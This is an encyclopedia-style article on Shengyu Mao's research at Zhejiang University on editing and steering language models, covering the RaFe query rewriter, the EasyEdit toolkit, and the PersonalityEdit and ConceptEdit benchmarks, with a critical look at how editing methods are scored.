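# Shengyu Mao: research on editing and steering language models at Zhejiang University

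## Mao's studies, research group and publications

Shengyu Mao is a researcher in natural language processing who has worked at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China. Most of Mao's papers concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and especially ways to change their behaviour after training. Model editing (or knowledge editing) changes a trained model's answers on a chosen subject without full retraining and with little effect on its other answers. Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Mao is first author of a benchmark for editing a model's personality, second author of one for editing its concepts and third author of a steering method.

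Little about Mao's career is public beyond author lists. ZJUNLP, the university's group for knowledge graphs and language technology, lists Mao as a master's student on its team page. The newest item on that page dates from June 2023, so Mao may have graduated since. Searches found no home page, Google Scholar profile, GitHub account or thesis. A library would probably file a thesis under Mao's name in Chinese characters, which the English-language papers do not give.

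Mao's latest known publication is a steering paper at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It is the last entry in *Shengyu Mao*, a list in the computer-science bibliography dblp. The list was last updated in October 2025, and no later paper has surfaced. *EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented the successor to the group's editing toolkit in November 2025, and Mao is not among its ten authors. Mao may have finished studying and left, but absence from one author list is weak evidence.

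### From online courses to language models

The two earliest papers on the list, *Community Enhanced Course Concept Recommendation in MOOCs with Multiple Entities* (2021) and *Deep Correlation based Concept Recommendation for MOOCs* (2022), are about recommending concepts to people who take massive open online courses. Pengyi Hao and Cong Bai co-wrote both, and Mao is first author of the second. These papers may be by a different Shengyu Mao, because neither Hao nor Bai appears on any later paper of Mao's, and bibliographies of this kind sometimes merge two people who share a name. The site CSAuthors, on its page *Shengyu Mao*, credits the same two papers to the same person, but it compiles its lists from a bibliographic database, so it is hardly an independent check. The dates would suit undergraduate work before a master's degree, but Mao's first degree is not on record.

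Mao's first paper with ZJUNLP, *Schema-aware Reference as Prompt*, came out as a preprint in October 2022. The group's leaders are Huajun Chen, a full professor who also directs the university's joint centre with Alibaba and Ant Group, and Ningyu Zhang, an associate professor. The group's older specialty is the knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked entities, and the preprint is about building such graphs from text with little training data. *SPEECH* (2023), also on information extraction, presents a model that detects events in text and the relations between them.

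*Knowledge Rumination for Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) turns to what a model already knows. According to the abstract on the ACL Anthology's *Shengyu Mao* page, models often hold relevant knowledge in their weights but fail to use it. The paper's method adds a prompt such as "As far as I know" to draw out this knowledge, then feeds it back into the model. EasyEdit, the group's toolkit for changing such knowledge, followed in August 2023. The preprint of *Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which presents the personality benchmark, came out in October. The survey *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) appeared in January 2024, and *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* in March.

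Two papers from 2024 are on other topics. *RaFe*, by Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), is about search queries. *Effective Demonstration Annotation for In-Context Learning* is about choosing which examples people should annotate for use in a model's prompt. The steering paper, *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, followed in 2025.

The table lists all twelve works by year of publication, counting a preprint and its published version as one. ACL and EMNLP are leading conferences on language processing, and "Findings" is a companion volume for peer-reviewed papers accepted outside the main programme.

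| Year | Paper | Venue | Mao's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *Community Enhanced Course Concept Recommendation* | KSEM | 2nd of 5 |
| 2022 | *Deep Correlation based Concept Recommendation* | SEKE | 1st of 3 |
| 2023 | *Schema-aware Reference as Prompt* | SIGIR | 2nd of 7 |
| 2023 | *SPEECH* | ACL | 2nd of 4 |
| 2023 | *Knowledge Rumination* | EMNLP | 3rd of 7 |
| 2024 | *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing* | preprint | 8th of 22 |
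| 2024 | *EasyEdit* | ACL, system demonstrations | 8th of 14 |
| 2024 | *Editing Personality* | NLPCC | 1st of 7 |
| 2024 | *Editing Conceptual Knowledge* | Findings of EMNLP | 2nd of 9 |
| 2024 | *RaFe* | Findings of EMNLP | 1st of 10 |
| 2024 | *Effective Demonstration Annotation* | EMNLP | 4th of 6 |
| 2025 | *Beyond Prompt Engineering* | ACL | 3rd of 7 |

Ningyu Zhang is an author of nine of the ten works since 2022 and is usually listed last, a position that tends to go to the supervisor in this field. Huajun Chen is an author of seven. Among others in or close to the group, Yunzhi Yao and Shumin Deng each co-wrote five works with Mao, Mengru Wang four and Xiaohan Wang three. Mengru Wang is first author of the steering paper, and Xiaohan Wang is first author of the concept benchmark.

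Yong Jiang and Pengjun Xie, both of Alibaba, are co-authors on four of Mao's papers. The personality paper and RaFe list Zhejiang University as Mao's only affiliation, and neither mentions an internship, though a student with this many Alibaba co-authors may well have interned there. RaFe's Chinese experiments use "an anonymous internal search engine", which suggests access to some company's systems, perhaps through the co-authors.

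### RaFe: learning to rewrite search queries

Language models produce false statements, and their knowledge goes out of date. One remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine fetches documents and the model uses them to answer. A user's wording often makes a poor search query, so many systems rewrite it first. Large models can do the rewriting, but small ones cost less to run. Small models need training, however, and earlier training methods depended on human labels for relevant documents, known correct answers or scores designed for one domain. Mao and colleagues instead used a general-purpose reranker that anyone can download. Search systems already use rerankers to score how well each document fits a query.

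Training starts with imitation. A large model produces rewrites for a pool of questions (60,000 training instances on the English side), and a small model, Qwen-7B, learns to copy a portion of them. The rest serve for feedback. To score a rewrite q′ of a question q, the system searches with q′, and the reranker then rates each document it finds against the original q. The score is the average:

S(q, q′) = (1/|D′|) · Σ r(q, d′), summed over the documents d′ in D′

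where D′ is the set of documents that q′ brings back and r is the reranker's rating. It matters that the rating uses q and not q′. A rewrite that drifts to another subject may find documents that suit it perfectly and miss what the user asked. In one of the paper's examples, a model with imitation training alone turned a question about which athlete into one about which competition.

Mao and colleagues used the score offline and online. Offline, they labeled a rewrite good if it scored above the mean for all the feedback rewrites, and bad otherwise. Two standard algorithms, DPO and KTO, can learn from these labels. DPO needs pairs of a good and a bad rewrite for the same question, while KTO needs only a label for each rewrite. In the online version, the small model writes new rewrites during training. The system runs the searches and scoring immediately, and a third algorithm, PPO, uses the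 results to update the model.

The English tests used the question sets Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and FreshQA, and the Chinese tests used WebQA and a translated FreshQA. Neither version of FreshQA was in the training data. When the rewrite replaced the user's query, most competing rewriters did worse than no rewriting, and RaFe's advantage was marginal. RaFe did best when the system pooled the documents from the original query and two rewrites, reranked them and kept the top five.

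For that setting, Mao and colleagues report a gain of 2–3% over all the baselines, including the unrewritten query. In their results, however, the best RaFe variant beats the unrewritten query by 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the test set, and the strongest rival rewriter by only 0.2 to 1.7 points. On the English FreshQA, for example, the scores are 62.6 without rewriting, 63.3 for the best rival and 65.0 for RaFe.

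Speed is therefore at least as strong an argument for RaFe as accuracy. Producing feedback for 30,000 instances took about 40 minutes with the reranker, compared with 78 hours with a language model that answered each question and checked the result. Rewriters trained on the language model's feedback mostly did slightly worse. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the reranker's ability may limit the gains, and that they did not test the method with specialised rerankers in narrower domains.

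### What an edit is

Retrieval works around a model's stale knowledge and leaves the knowledge itself in place. Model editing goes after the answer the model would give unaided. The definitions that Mao's editing papers build on appear in the toolkit paper, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *EasyEdit*. An edit consists of an input x and an output y that the model should give for x but currently does not. Their example is the question of who is president of the United States, for a model whose training data stopped too early, with "Joe Biden" as the new answer. (It was right when they wrote it.)

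Nobody wants to change the response to one exact string of words. "The leader of the United States is" should now lead to Biden too, while a question about the president of France should get the answer it always got. The editing scope is the set of inputs whose answers the edit is meant to change. Three measures follow from it:

- Reliability is how often the edited model gives the intended output for the edited input itself.
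- Generalization is how often the edit holds when the tester rewords the input.
- Locality is how often answers outside the editing scope stay unchanged.

Wang and colleagues add a harder test, portability, which measures whether the model can use the new fact in a further step of reasoning. For example, a model that has learned of a new president should also change its answer about who the president's spouse is. The number of edits also matters. A tester can restore the original weights after each edit, apply a batch of edits together, or make edits one after another so that they accumulate. This last method, called sequential editing, comes closest to maintaining a model in use.

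### EasyEdit and six editing methods

ZJUNLP started EasyEdit in March 2023, when editing methods were difficult to compare because each came with its own code and test conditions. The toolkit provides a single interface for the methods. A user chooses a model and a method and supplies the prompt and the new answer, and the software returns the edited model with its scores. Wang and colleagues presented EasyEdit at ACL in Bangkok in August 2024. It now includes Mao's benchmarks for personality and concepts, and six of EasyEdit's methods appear repeatedly in Mao's work.

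Fine-tuning (FT), the straightforward option, trains some of the model's weights further on the new answer. The toolkit paper's version, FT-L, trains a single layer and limits how much each weight can change.

MEND uses a small network trained beforehand. The network converts the gradient that fine-tuning would follow (the direction in which each weight should move) into a weight change that does less damage to the model's other behavior.

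SERAC stores edits outside the model and uses a classifier to check whether a new question matches one of them. Matching questions go to a small extra model, and the original model handles the others.

IKE also leaves the weights unchanged. It puts the new fact into the prompt with worked examples of the edit, and the model has to infer from the examples when the new fact applies.

ROME alters the model's internal activity to find the layer a fact depends on. It then changes that layer's weights so that the model gives the new answer for the same subject.

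MEMIT applies the same idea to many facts in one operation. It spreads the change across several layers.

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using ZsRE, a set of factual questions with reworded versions. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 56.9 | 52.0 | 96.3 | 51.0 |
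| MEND | 94.2 | 90.3 | 97.0 | 57.0 |
| SERAC | 99.5 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 57.8 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.2 | 67.6 |
| ROME | 92.5 | 87.0 | 99.6 | 57.5 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 86.0 | 99.5 | 60.6 |

SERAC scores close to perfect on the other measures but less well on portability. Its small extra model can repeat the new answer but contains too little related knowledge to reason from it. IKE scores best on portability but has lower locality, because text in the prompt also affects the answers to unrelated questions. Speed also varies considerably. On the first LLaMA model of the same size, ten edits took about 5 seconds with IKE and about 6 with MEND, compared with roughly three minutes with either ROME or MEMIT.

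Wang and colleagues conclude that editing beats fine-tuning in reliability and generalization. The table supports this for FT-L, a rather limited form of fine-tuning. In March 2024 the maintainers added another form, FT-M, which trains the chosen layer on the target answer alone. They report on EasyEdit's project page that FT-M performs better than FT-L, so the gap between editing and ordinary training is probably narrower than it appears from the 2023 figures.

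In the 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues introduced KnowEdit, a benchmark for inserting, modifying and erasing knowledge. They too were optimistic, judging that current methods update facts with minimal disruption to a model's other abilities. But they also found that procedures for locating a fact tended to pick out the parts of the network tied to the entity, not to the whole fact. If that is right, editing those parts, as ROME and related methods do, could disturb other facts the model stores about the same person or place.

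A later and harsher test, described by He, Song and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, had edited models write out their answers unaided. This is harder than teacher forcing, where the tester supplies the correct words so far and checks only the next one. Methods that change weights performed poorly under these realistic conditions, and He and colleagues see more promise in giving the model the new information as context. Chi Zhang, Mengqi Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that sequential editing, in which edits are made one after another, often destroys a model's general abilities, especially when the method changes weights. Scores above 90 for MEND, ROME and MEMIT are therefore a poor guide to how well an edited model would work in practice.

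An edit to a model's weights is meant to change particular answers and remains until someone reverses it, whereas steering lasts only while it is applied. The software in *EasyEdit2*, for example, uses steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity, to shift the model's behaviour without changing its parameters.

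## Editing a model's personality

Most model editing in 2023 concerned facts. Mao's paper on personality applied the same methods to opinions. A question such as "What is your opinion of Coldplay?" has no correct answer, so an edit can change only how the model answers. In one of the paper's examples, the open model GPT-J calls the band "alright" in one reply and says it is a huge fan in another. The task was to make such replies reflect one personality trait clearly and consistently.

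An edit consists of a topic and a target trait. For example, after an edit for Coldplay and neuroticism, the model might reply that the hype around the band can feel overwhelming. Only its replies about that topic should change, so the scope of the edit is simpler to define than for a fact, where the tester has to work out which other questions share the answer.

Other researchers had already given models a personality with a fixed persona prompt that applied to everything the model wrote. Mao and colleagues wanted finer control and hoped for edits that would persist without a prompt. They write that nobody knows whether a model has a personality, and that they only simulate changes in behaviour.

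### Three of the Big Five traits

The Big Five is a standard model in psychology that describes personality by neuroticism, extraversion, agreeableness, openness to experience and conscientiousness. Mao and colleagues needed traits that show clearly in a short opinion and are easy to tell apart. They chose extraversion and neuroticism because psychologists understand the processes behind these two best.

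To choose among the other three, they generated opinions on 30 topics for each of the five traits and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, score each opinion for every trait. Opinions meant to show another trait often scored high on conscientiousness, sometimes higher than on the intended trait, so they dropped conscientiousness. Openness and agreeableness overlapped somewhat, and after reading dozens of examples, they kept agreeableness because it was more distinct. The benchmark is therefore easier than one covering all five traits would be, because it leaves out the traits hardest to tell apart.

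Mao and colleagues also had to distinguish personality from sentiment. The closest earlier dataset, ConvSent, was about making a dialogue model positive or negative on a chosen topic. The new benchmark would add little if neuroticism only meant disliking a topic, such as Coldplay, and extraversion only meant liking it. They therefore used facets, the narrower components into which a psychological questionnaire called the NEO PI-R divides each trait. For example, anxiety and depression are facets of neuroticism, and excitement-seeking is a facet of extraversion.

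The paper's sample opinions about the French city of Arras differ by trait. The one for assertiveness (extraversion) promises that visitors won't be disappointed. The one for morality (agreeableness) mentions appreciating the past and making "morally conscious decisions". The one for depression (neuroticism) says even beautiful places don't always bring happiness.

Facets distinguish the two positive-sounding opinions, but they probably help less with neuroticism, which edited models still express mostly as dislike. Mao and colleagues noticed that the models used stock phrases for this trait, such as "I'm just not a fan of" and "is just so... basic". An ordinary sentiment classifier would catch most of these.

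### Building the dataset

The benchmark, PersonalityEdit, takes its topics from ConvSent. Language models tend to write better about well-known subjects, so Mao and colleagues kept only topics with more than 5,000 Wikipedia page views and sampled 2,000 of them. GPT-4 then wrote nine opinions on each topic, 18,000 in total, each while playing a person with a given personality facet. The training set has 1,600 topics, and the development and test sets have 200 each.

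Graduate students in the laboratory checked the opinions on the first 200 topics by hand. That left 1,800 good examples, of which 1,600 went to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model. It named the right trait for 95.5% of the other 200. For the remaining topics, the classifier discarded opinions that did not match their intended trait, and people checked a subset of what was left. (The paper's ethics statement has people checking all the data, which is hard to square with this account.)

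Mao and colleagues then trained a second RoBERTa classifier on the finished training set to score edited models. It reached 97.75% accuracy on the test set, but it had learned from opinions that the first classifier had already approved, and most of the test opinions had passed the same filter. Its accuracy therefore shows that the filtered GPT-4 text is easy to sort, and it may do worse on text from an edited Llama model. It also has to choose one of the three traits for any text, even a bland sentence that shows none of them.

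### Five measures

Two of the benchmark's measures, edit success (ES) and drawdown (DD), use the opinions that GPT-4 wrote in advance. The tester never asks the edited model to write anything, and only calculates how probable the model makes the existing text. The formula for edit success is

ES = σ(ℓₑ(y₊) − ℓₑ(y₋)) · min{1, exp(ℓₑ(y₊) − ℓ_b(y₊))}

where y₊ is an opinion with the target trait and y₋ is one with a different trait. ℓ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under the edited model e or the base model b, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first factor is high when the edited model finds the target opinion more probable than the other one. The second factor lowers the score if the edit has made the target opinion less probable than it was before.

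Suppose the edited model gives the target opinion an average of −2 and the other opinion −3. The first factor is then σ(1), or 0.73. If the base model gave the target opinion −2.2, there is no penalty and ES is 0.73. If the base model gave it −1.2, the second factor is exp(−0.8), or 0.45, and ES drops to 0.33.

Drawdown measures unwanted changes to the model's opinions on other topics, so lower is better. It is the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the base and edited models on those topics.

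The other three measures use text that the edited model generates. Accuracy is the share of the model's opinions that the classifier assigns to the target trait.

The Target Personality Edit Index (TPEI) measures movement towards the target. It is the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction and the target trait before the edit, minus the same quantity afterwards. For a single target trait, this comes to

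TPEI = ln(probability of the target trait after the edit / probability before it)

If the classifier's probability for neuroticism rises from 0.2 to 0.8, TPEI is ln 4, or about 1.39. A rise from 0.8 to 0.99 gives only 0.21, so edits score highest on the index when the original opinion was far from the target. An edit that moves the text away from the target gets a negative score.

For the Personality Adjective Evaluation (PAE), GPT-4 reads a list of adjectives for the target trait, such as "tense, nervous, anxious" for neuroticism, and rates how well they fit the opinion, from 1 to 5. PAE is the rating after the edit minus the rating before, so it can range from −4 to 4. In one example, the original reply praises the football club Shakhtar Donetsk and the edited one shows no enthusiasm. GPT-4's rating for neuroticism rose from 3 to 4, while a human's rose from 2 to 4. Mao and colleagues found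 that GPT-4 often gave a 3 where people would give a 1 or a 5, so PAE may understate large changes. Their list of adjectives for agreeableness includes both "honest" and "dishonest", presumably by mistake.

### Results on Llama 2

Mao and colleagues tested MEND, SERAC, IKE and a plain prompt. IKE was here little more than a longer prompt, with an instruction to show the target trait on the chosen topic and a worked example for each trait. The plain prompt left out the examples. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat, the smallest chat model in Meta's Llama 2 series:

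| Method | Where the edit is | Accuracy of generated opinions |
|---|---|---|
| IKE | prompt with examples | 72.00% |
| Plain prompt | prompt | 68.50% |
| MEND | model's weights | 29.82% |
| SERAC | small extra model | no fluent text to score |

Guessing among three equally common traits would give 33.3%, so MEND did slightly worse than chance, even after Mao and colleagues removed its incoherent replies.

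On ES and DD, however, MEND and SERAC beat both prompt-based methods, probably because their training works on the same probabilities that ES and DD measure. ES uses teacher forcing, which supplies all the earlier words, so a model can learn to make GPT-4's sentences more probable and still be unable to write a good sentence of its own. When Mao and colleagues tried different amounts of MEND training on this model, ES rose at first, then became erratic, while accuracy fell throughout.

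The paper's most useful conclusion is that ES and DD are not reliable for edits to generated text. Mao and colleagues suggest keeping the training objective separate from the measure, and they later made a similar criticism of tests of factual edits. EasyEdit's personality task still includes both kinds of measure, and Wang and colleagues also offer the classifier for download there.

The results for individual traits are less clear. Before editing, the classifier mostly labelled the models' opinions as extraverted or neurotic, and rarely as agreeable. Yet agreeableness was the easiest trait to produce by editing, and extraversion was the hardest. Mao and colleagues take the success with agreeableness as a sign that IKE changes the output, which seems fair because the models rarely sounded agreeable beforehand.

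### Weaknesses of the benchmark

The two methods that worked tell the model how to answer and don't change its weights. Adding three worked examples to a plain instruction improved the result by only 3.5 percentage points. Mao and colleagues say that current methods are unsatisfactory and that they would prefer lasting edits.

The benchmark also relies too heavily on GPT-4, which generated the opinions used to train the classifier and also gives the PAE ratings. An edited model could score well by copying GPT-4's portrayal of a neurotic person, which may be closer to a caricature than to the trait psychologists measure. The paper includes human ratings for only a small set of cases.

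An opinion on one topic is weak evidence of a trait. Psychologists use traits to describe patterns across many situations, and someone who finds Coldplay depressing may be cheerful about everything else. The task requires the model's other opinions to stay the same, so even a perfectly edited model would sound neurotic only about the edited topic. "Editing the tone of an opinion" would be a more accurate name. Leaving other topics unchanged is half of the task, but only DD measures it. The three measures of generated text cover only what the model writes about the edited topic.

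### Writing self-descriptions into the weights

A later method, PALETTE, edits a model's weights to give it a general personality. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) present it in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Relevant Knowledge Editing*, where they argue that prompts often fail to overcome a model's built-in biases. PALETTE uses 12 queries about the model itself, rather than about a topic such as a band or a city. It writes the desired answers into the weights with r-ROME, a variant of ROME, and so treats a model's statements about itself much like facts.

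This deals with two of the benchmark's problems. The edit needs no prompt when the model is in use, and a change in how the model describes itself could affect its replies on any subject. The edit also needs far less data than the 14,400 opinions in PersonalityEdit's training set. Hwang and colleagues tested whether the edited personality persisted when prompts asked for the opposite one, and checked the quality of the responses. People judged some of the output, but the main judge was GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, so the grading still relies on one company's models.

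Changing weights can have side effects too. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues found that methods that find and modify the individual neurons behind a personality change the personality but reduce the model's overall performance, because the same neurons also support general knowledge. Their work concerns neuron editing, not r-ROME, but the risk may well be similar.

### Changing the personality while the model runs

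Another approach changes the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, rather than its weights. In *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) used PersonalityEdit to find where traits show up in these states. They asked 11 open models for opinions and told them to answer with one of the three traits. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify the requested trait from the hidden state.

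They scored the classifiers by V-information, which measures how much the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the trait. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, V-information averaged 0.42 in the first four layers and about 1.10 from layer 12 upwards. The maximum for three equally common labels is ln 3, or 1.0986, so the traits are almost perfectly separable in the upper layers. But the prompt named the trait, so the classifiers may partly have detected the instruction rather than a way of answering.

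To change the personality, Ju and colleagues push the hidden state across the boundary that each classifier has learned. They repeat this at every layer and for every new token, unless the classifier already recognises the target trait. The change is

Δ = [(σ⁻¹(p̂) − b − w·R) / ‖w‖] · (w / ‖w‖)

where R is the hidden state, w and b are the classifier's weights and bias for the target trait, and p̂ is the desired probability. σ⁻¹ converts that probability into a classifier score. The formula gives the shortest move that reaches the desired score. In practice this is steering, though the paper calls it editing.

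They tested it under harder conditions than Mao and colleagues had used. The prompt asked for one trait while the edit aimed for another, in six combinations. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, their method succeeded in 44.33% of cases on average, compared with 32.66% for IKE and 30.28% for MEND. On the instruction-trained version, IKE succeeded in only 10.87%, evidently because the worked example it puts in the prompt has little effect when the same prompt also asks for something else.

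MEND's average of 31.82% on Llama 2 combines success rates of 96.97% and 93.94% when the target was extraversion with zero in the other four combinations. The classifier labelled nearly everything MEND produced as extraverted, whatever the target. A similar pattern may explain MEND's near-chance score in the 2023 experiments.

Ju and colleagues write that their method consistently does much better than the others. But it turned neurotic replies into agreeable ones in only 1.67% to 3.33% of cases, depending on the model, while IKE succeeded in 6.67% to 13.33%. Their method did much better at the reverse change, succeeding in 48.57% of cases on the Llama 3.1 base model, compared with zero for both rivals. Their explanation is that neuroticism and agreeableness lie far apart in the middle layers, with extraversion between them. That would account for extraversion being an easy target, but not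 for the difference between the two directions.

The side effects were small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.75% before the change and at least 63.15% after it, compared with about 59% after MEND. Training took 0.1 hours instead of MEND's 48.5, but each response took 0.56 minutes, nearly three times as long as without any edit. Ju and colleagues still graded with GPT-4 ratings and a RoBERTa classifier trained on PersonalityEdit, so the doubts about both measures in the benchmark also apply to their results.

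### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a simpler and more general technique, the persona vector, which is a steering vector for a character trait such as sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree). The user only has to describe the trait in ordinary language. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), the software then generates five instructions that bring out the trait, five that bring out its opposite, and 40 questions, half for finding the vector and half for testing it.

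A persona vector is the average activation when the model shows a trait minus the average when it does not. Adding the vector during use strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can also use persona vectors to monitor a model's character, and perhaps to correct unwanted changes caused by fine-tuning. PersonalityEdit offers nothing comparable because its classifier analyzes only the finished text. It is also limited to three traits and one topic at a time, while persona vectors are not.

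However, detecting a trait is easier than controlling it. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) studies all of the Big Five traits in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers generated descriptions of 406 fictional characters with scores for each trait, then used linear regression to find a direction for each trait at each layer. The directions detected personality well. They also steered the model reliably when it chose between fixed answers, but had limited influence on open-ended text or when the prompt contained additional context. Mao and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2023, when good scores on fixed text did not carry over to opinions the model wrote itself.

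Combining traits is harder still. One recent method extracts ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five scale, and adds or subtracts them to compose a personality. This works best if the vectors are roughly at right angles, so that steering along one has little effect on the others. But Bhandari and colleagues found in 2026 that the Big Five directions depend on one another, according to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026). Making a model more agreeable could then also make it more conscientious or more open, the two traits that Mao and colleagues left out because they overlapped with the others.

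## Editing a model's definition of a concept

An edit to a model's opinion of Coldplay should leave everything else alone, but an edit to a concept ought to spread. If "publisher" came to mean a very tall building, Victoria University Press would no longer be a publisher. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, tested whether language models follow through in this way. Once a model has a new definition of "publisher", does it also change its answers about which things are publishers? (A different Wang led the EasyEdit paper.)

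Editing a concept promised to be more efficient than earlier methods, which changed facts case by case, because a single edit might update everything that falls under the concept. The paper's example is Camelidae, the camel family. People who accepted that Camelidae live in water and breathe through gills would conclude that the llama isn't one of them.

### The ConceptEdit benchmark

The benchmark, ConceptEdit, takes its concepts from DBpedia, a public database that arranges classes of things in a tree. An earlier dataset had collected 783 of these classes, with up to 20 randomly chosen members, or instances, of each. Wang and colleagues removed the classes that had no instances, which left 452 concepts and 8,767 instances under 22 superclasses, the broadest categories in the tree. They took definitions from Wikidata, another public database, and replaced the unclear ones by hand. They seem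 to have checked the instances less carefully, since those listed for "military person" include an infantry regiment and a civil war.

Each edit replaces a concept's definition with a false one taken from another concept. Given the prompt "The definition of publisher is", the edited model should continue with the new definition. In the "intra" version, the new definition comes from a concept in the same superclass, so a publisher is defined as a group of sports teams or athletes. In the "inter" version, it comes from a concept in a different superclass, and a publisher is defined as a "very tall building".

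The generalization test uses 20 rewordings of the input, such as "When we refer to publisher, we are talking about". The locality test uses the definition of an unrelated concept.

### Instance Change and Concept Consistency

Wang and colleagues added two measures of their own. Instance Change compares the model's answers to a yes-or-no question before and after the edit:

Instance Change = M(t ∈ C) − M′(t ∈ C*)

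where t is an instance, C is the original concept and C* is the redefined one. M is 1 if the original model says that t belongs to the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and M′ is the same for the edited model. If the model accepts Victoria University Press as a publisher before the edit and rejects it afterwards, the score is 1 − 0 = 1. If it still accepts it, the score is 0. A change from no to yes gives −1. The paper reports the average as a percentage.

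Every Instance Change score in the paper is a whole multiple of 1/452, so the test apparently used one instance per concept and left most of the 8,767 instances unused. The measure also treats any change from yes to no as a success, so a damaged model that answered no to everything would score very well. The test did not check whether the edited models accepted new instances, such as a skyscraper as a publisher. The prompt also opens with two worked examples, one of which gives the firm FrancoAngeli as a publisher. This example contradicts the edit when "publisher" is the edited concept.

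To measure Concept Consistency, GPT-4 compares the edited model's definition of a concept with the new and original definitions. The score is 1 if the model's definition is closer to the new one, −1 if closer to the original and 0 if it resembles neither. In one case, the original definition was "biomolecule consisting of chains of amino acid residues" and the new one was "pure chemical substance consisting of two or more different chemical elements". The edited model wrote about "pure chemical compounds that are composed of two or more different elements", which deserves a 1. In another case, the definition was supposed to change from a beach volleyball player to a candidate for an award or position. The model described someone with "the potential to participate" in beach volleyball, which is still the old concept and deserves a −1.

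A graduate student scored 50 of these texts independently and disagreed with GPT-4 on only three. They agreed on every text that scored 1.

### New wording, old classification

These are the intra results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The last two columns count generated definitions, out of 452. The fine-tuning method is FT-M, the stronger of EasyEdit's two versions, and the prompt method puts the new definition at the start of the prompt.

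| Method | Reliability | Locality | Instance Change | Close to new definition | Close to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 84.53% | 0.66% | 366 | 71 |
| ROME | 92.46% | 92.75% | 32.74% | 202 | 184 |
| MEMIT | 91.18% | 89.89% | 30.75% | 264 | 122 |
| Prompt | 89.20% | 76.92% | 3.76% | 302 | 139 |

Fine-tuning was the best method for changing the definition but the worst for changing the classification. Its Instance Change score corresponds to 3 of 452 concepts, compared with 148 for ROME.

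A method can change only the wording of a definition because the wording is all that it trains. Fine-tuning makes a particular string of words more probable after "The definition of publisher is", and that objective doesn't involve Victoria University Press. The model also has other reasons to call it a publisher, such as the word "Press" in its name and whatever the training text said about the firm. It can therefore answer without checking the definition. The prompt method provides good evidence for this, since the model still gave its old answer in nearly every case when the new definition was in the same prompt as the yes-or-no question, ahead of the two worked examples.

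ROME and MEMIT may do better because they change what the network computes when it processes the concept's name, which also appears in the yes-or-no question. Alternatively, they may disrupt the concept without properly replacing it. ROME changed the most classifications but produced the fewest correct definitions, and 66 of its definitions resembled neither the new one nor the original. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the concepts with new definitions were the same ones whose instances were classified differently, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

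The pattern also varies by model. On Mistral-7B, fine-tuning changed no classifications, and MEMIT did best with 16.81%. On the older GPT-J, fine-tuning did best with 19.25%, but its locality was only 57.86%, which again suggests some general disruption. The prompt method scored −18.14% on GPT-J because the model accepted some instances after the edit that it had rejected before.

The paper's abstract says that editing can "distort the related instantial knowledge", but its conclusion reports "a very limited impact on the underlying instances". The conclusion fits the table better. The highest Instance Change score for any model, 35.62% for MEMIT in the inter version on Llama 2, means that nearly two-thirds of the classifications did not change. Instance Change also does not measure distortion, since the paper counts a higher score as better. The paper would need to test classifications that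 should have stayed the same to show distortion, but it has no such test.

### Perfect scores and wrong sentences

Fine-tuning had a reliability of 100%, yet 86 of its 452 generated definitions were not close to the new one. In one of the paper's examples, the new definition was "the period of time when the sun is visible in the sky" and reliability was perfect, but the model wrote "the period during which organized baseball games are played". Another edit had a reliability of only 0.8571 but produced "sportsperson that plays curling", which is correct except in form.

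The cause is teacher forcing, which prevents an early mistake from affecting the rest of the sentence, as in PersonalityEdit's probability-based measures. If the model always wrote its most probable token, a perfect score would still guarantee the right definition, because each correct token would lead to the next. But Wang and colleagues point out that real text generation also uses sampling, which sometimes picks a less probable token. Definitions in ConceptEdit average about 13 tokens, longer than most answers in factual benchmarks, so generation can go wrong at more points.

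A year later, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) made a much broader case against this kind of scoring. The researchers edited Llama-2-7b-chat to correct its wrong answers to a set of questions, then had it answer the same questions without help. Six editing methods averaged 38.5%, compared with roughly 96% under the usual scoring.

Yang and colleagues then varied one condition at a time on Llama-3-8B. Removing teacher forcing had the largest effect when the prompt also contained instructions. In that case, FT-M fell from 93.7% to 80.0% and ROME from 93.0% to 85.1%. When the prompt contained only the question, FT-M stayed at 100%, as one would expect if the model always outputs its most probable token.

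The larger error came from cutting off each answer at the length of the correct one. When the model generated its full answer, FT-M's score on the bare question fell from 100% to 20.2%. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. Yang and colleagues did not test ConceptEdit, but its reliability scores have the same two weaknesses. Concept Consistency avoids both, so it is a better measure of whether a definition has changed.

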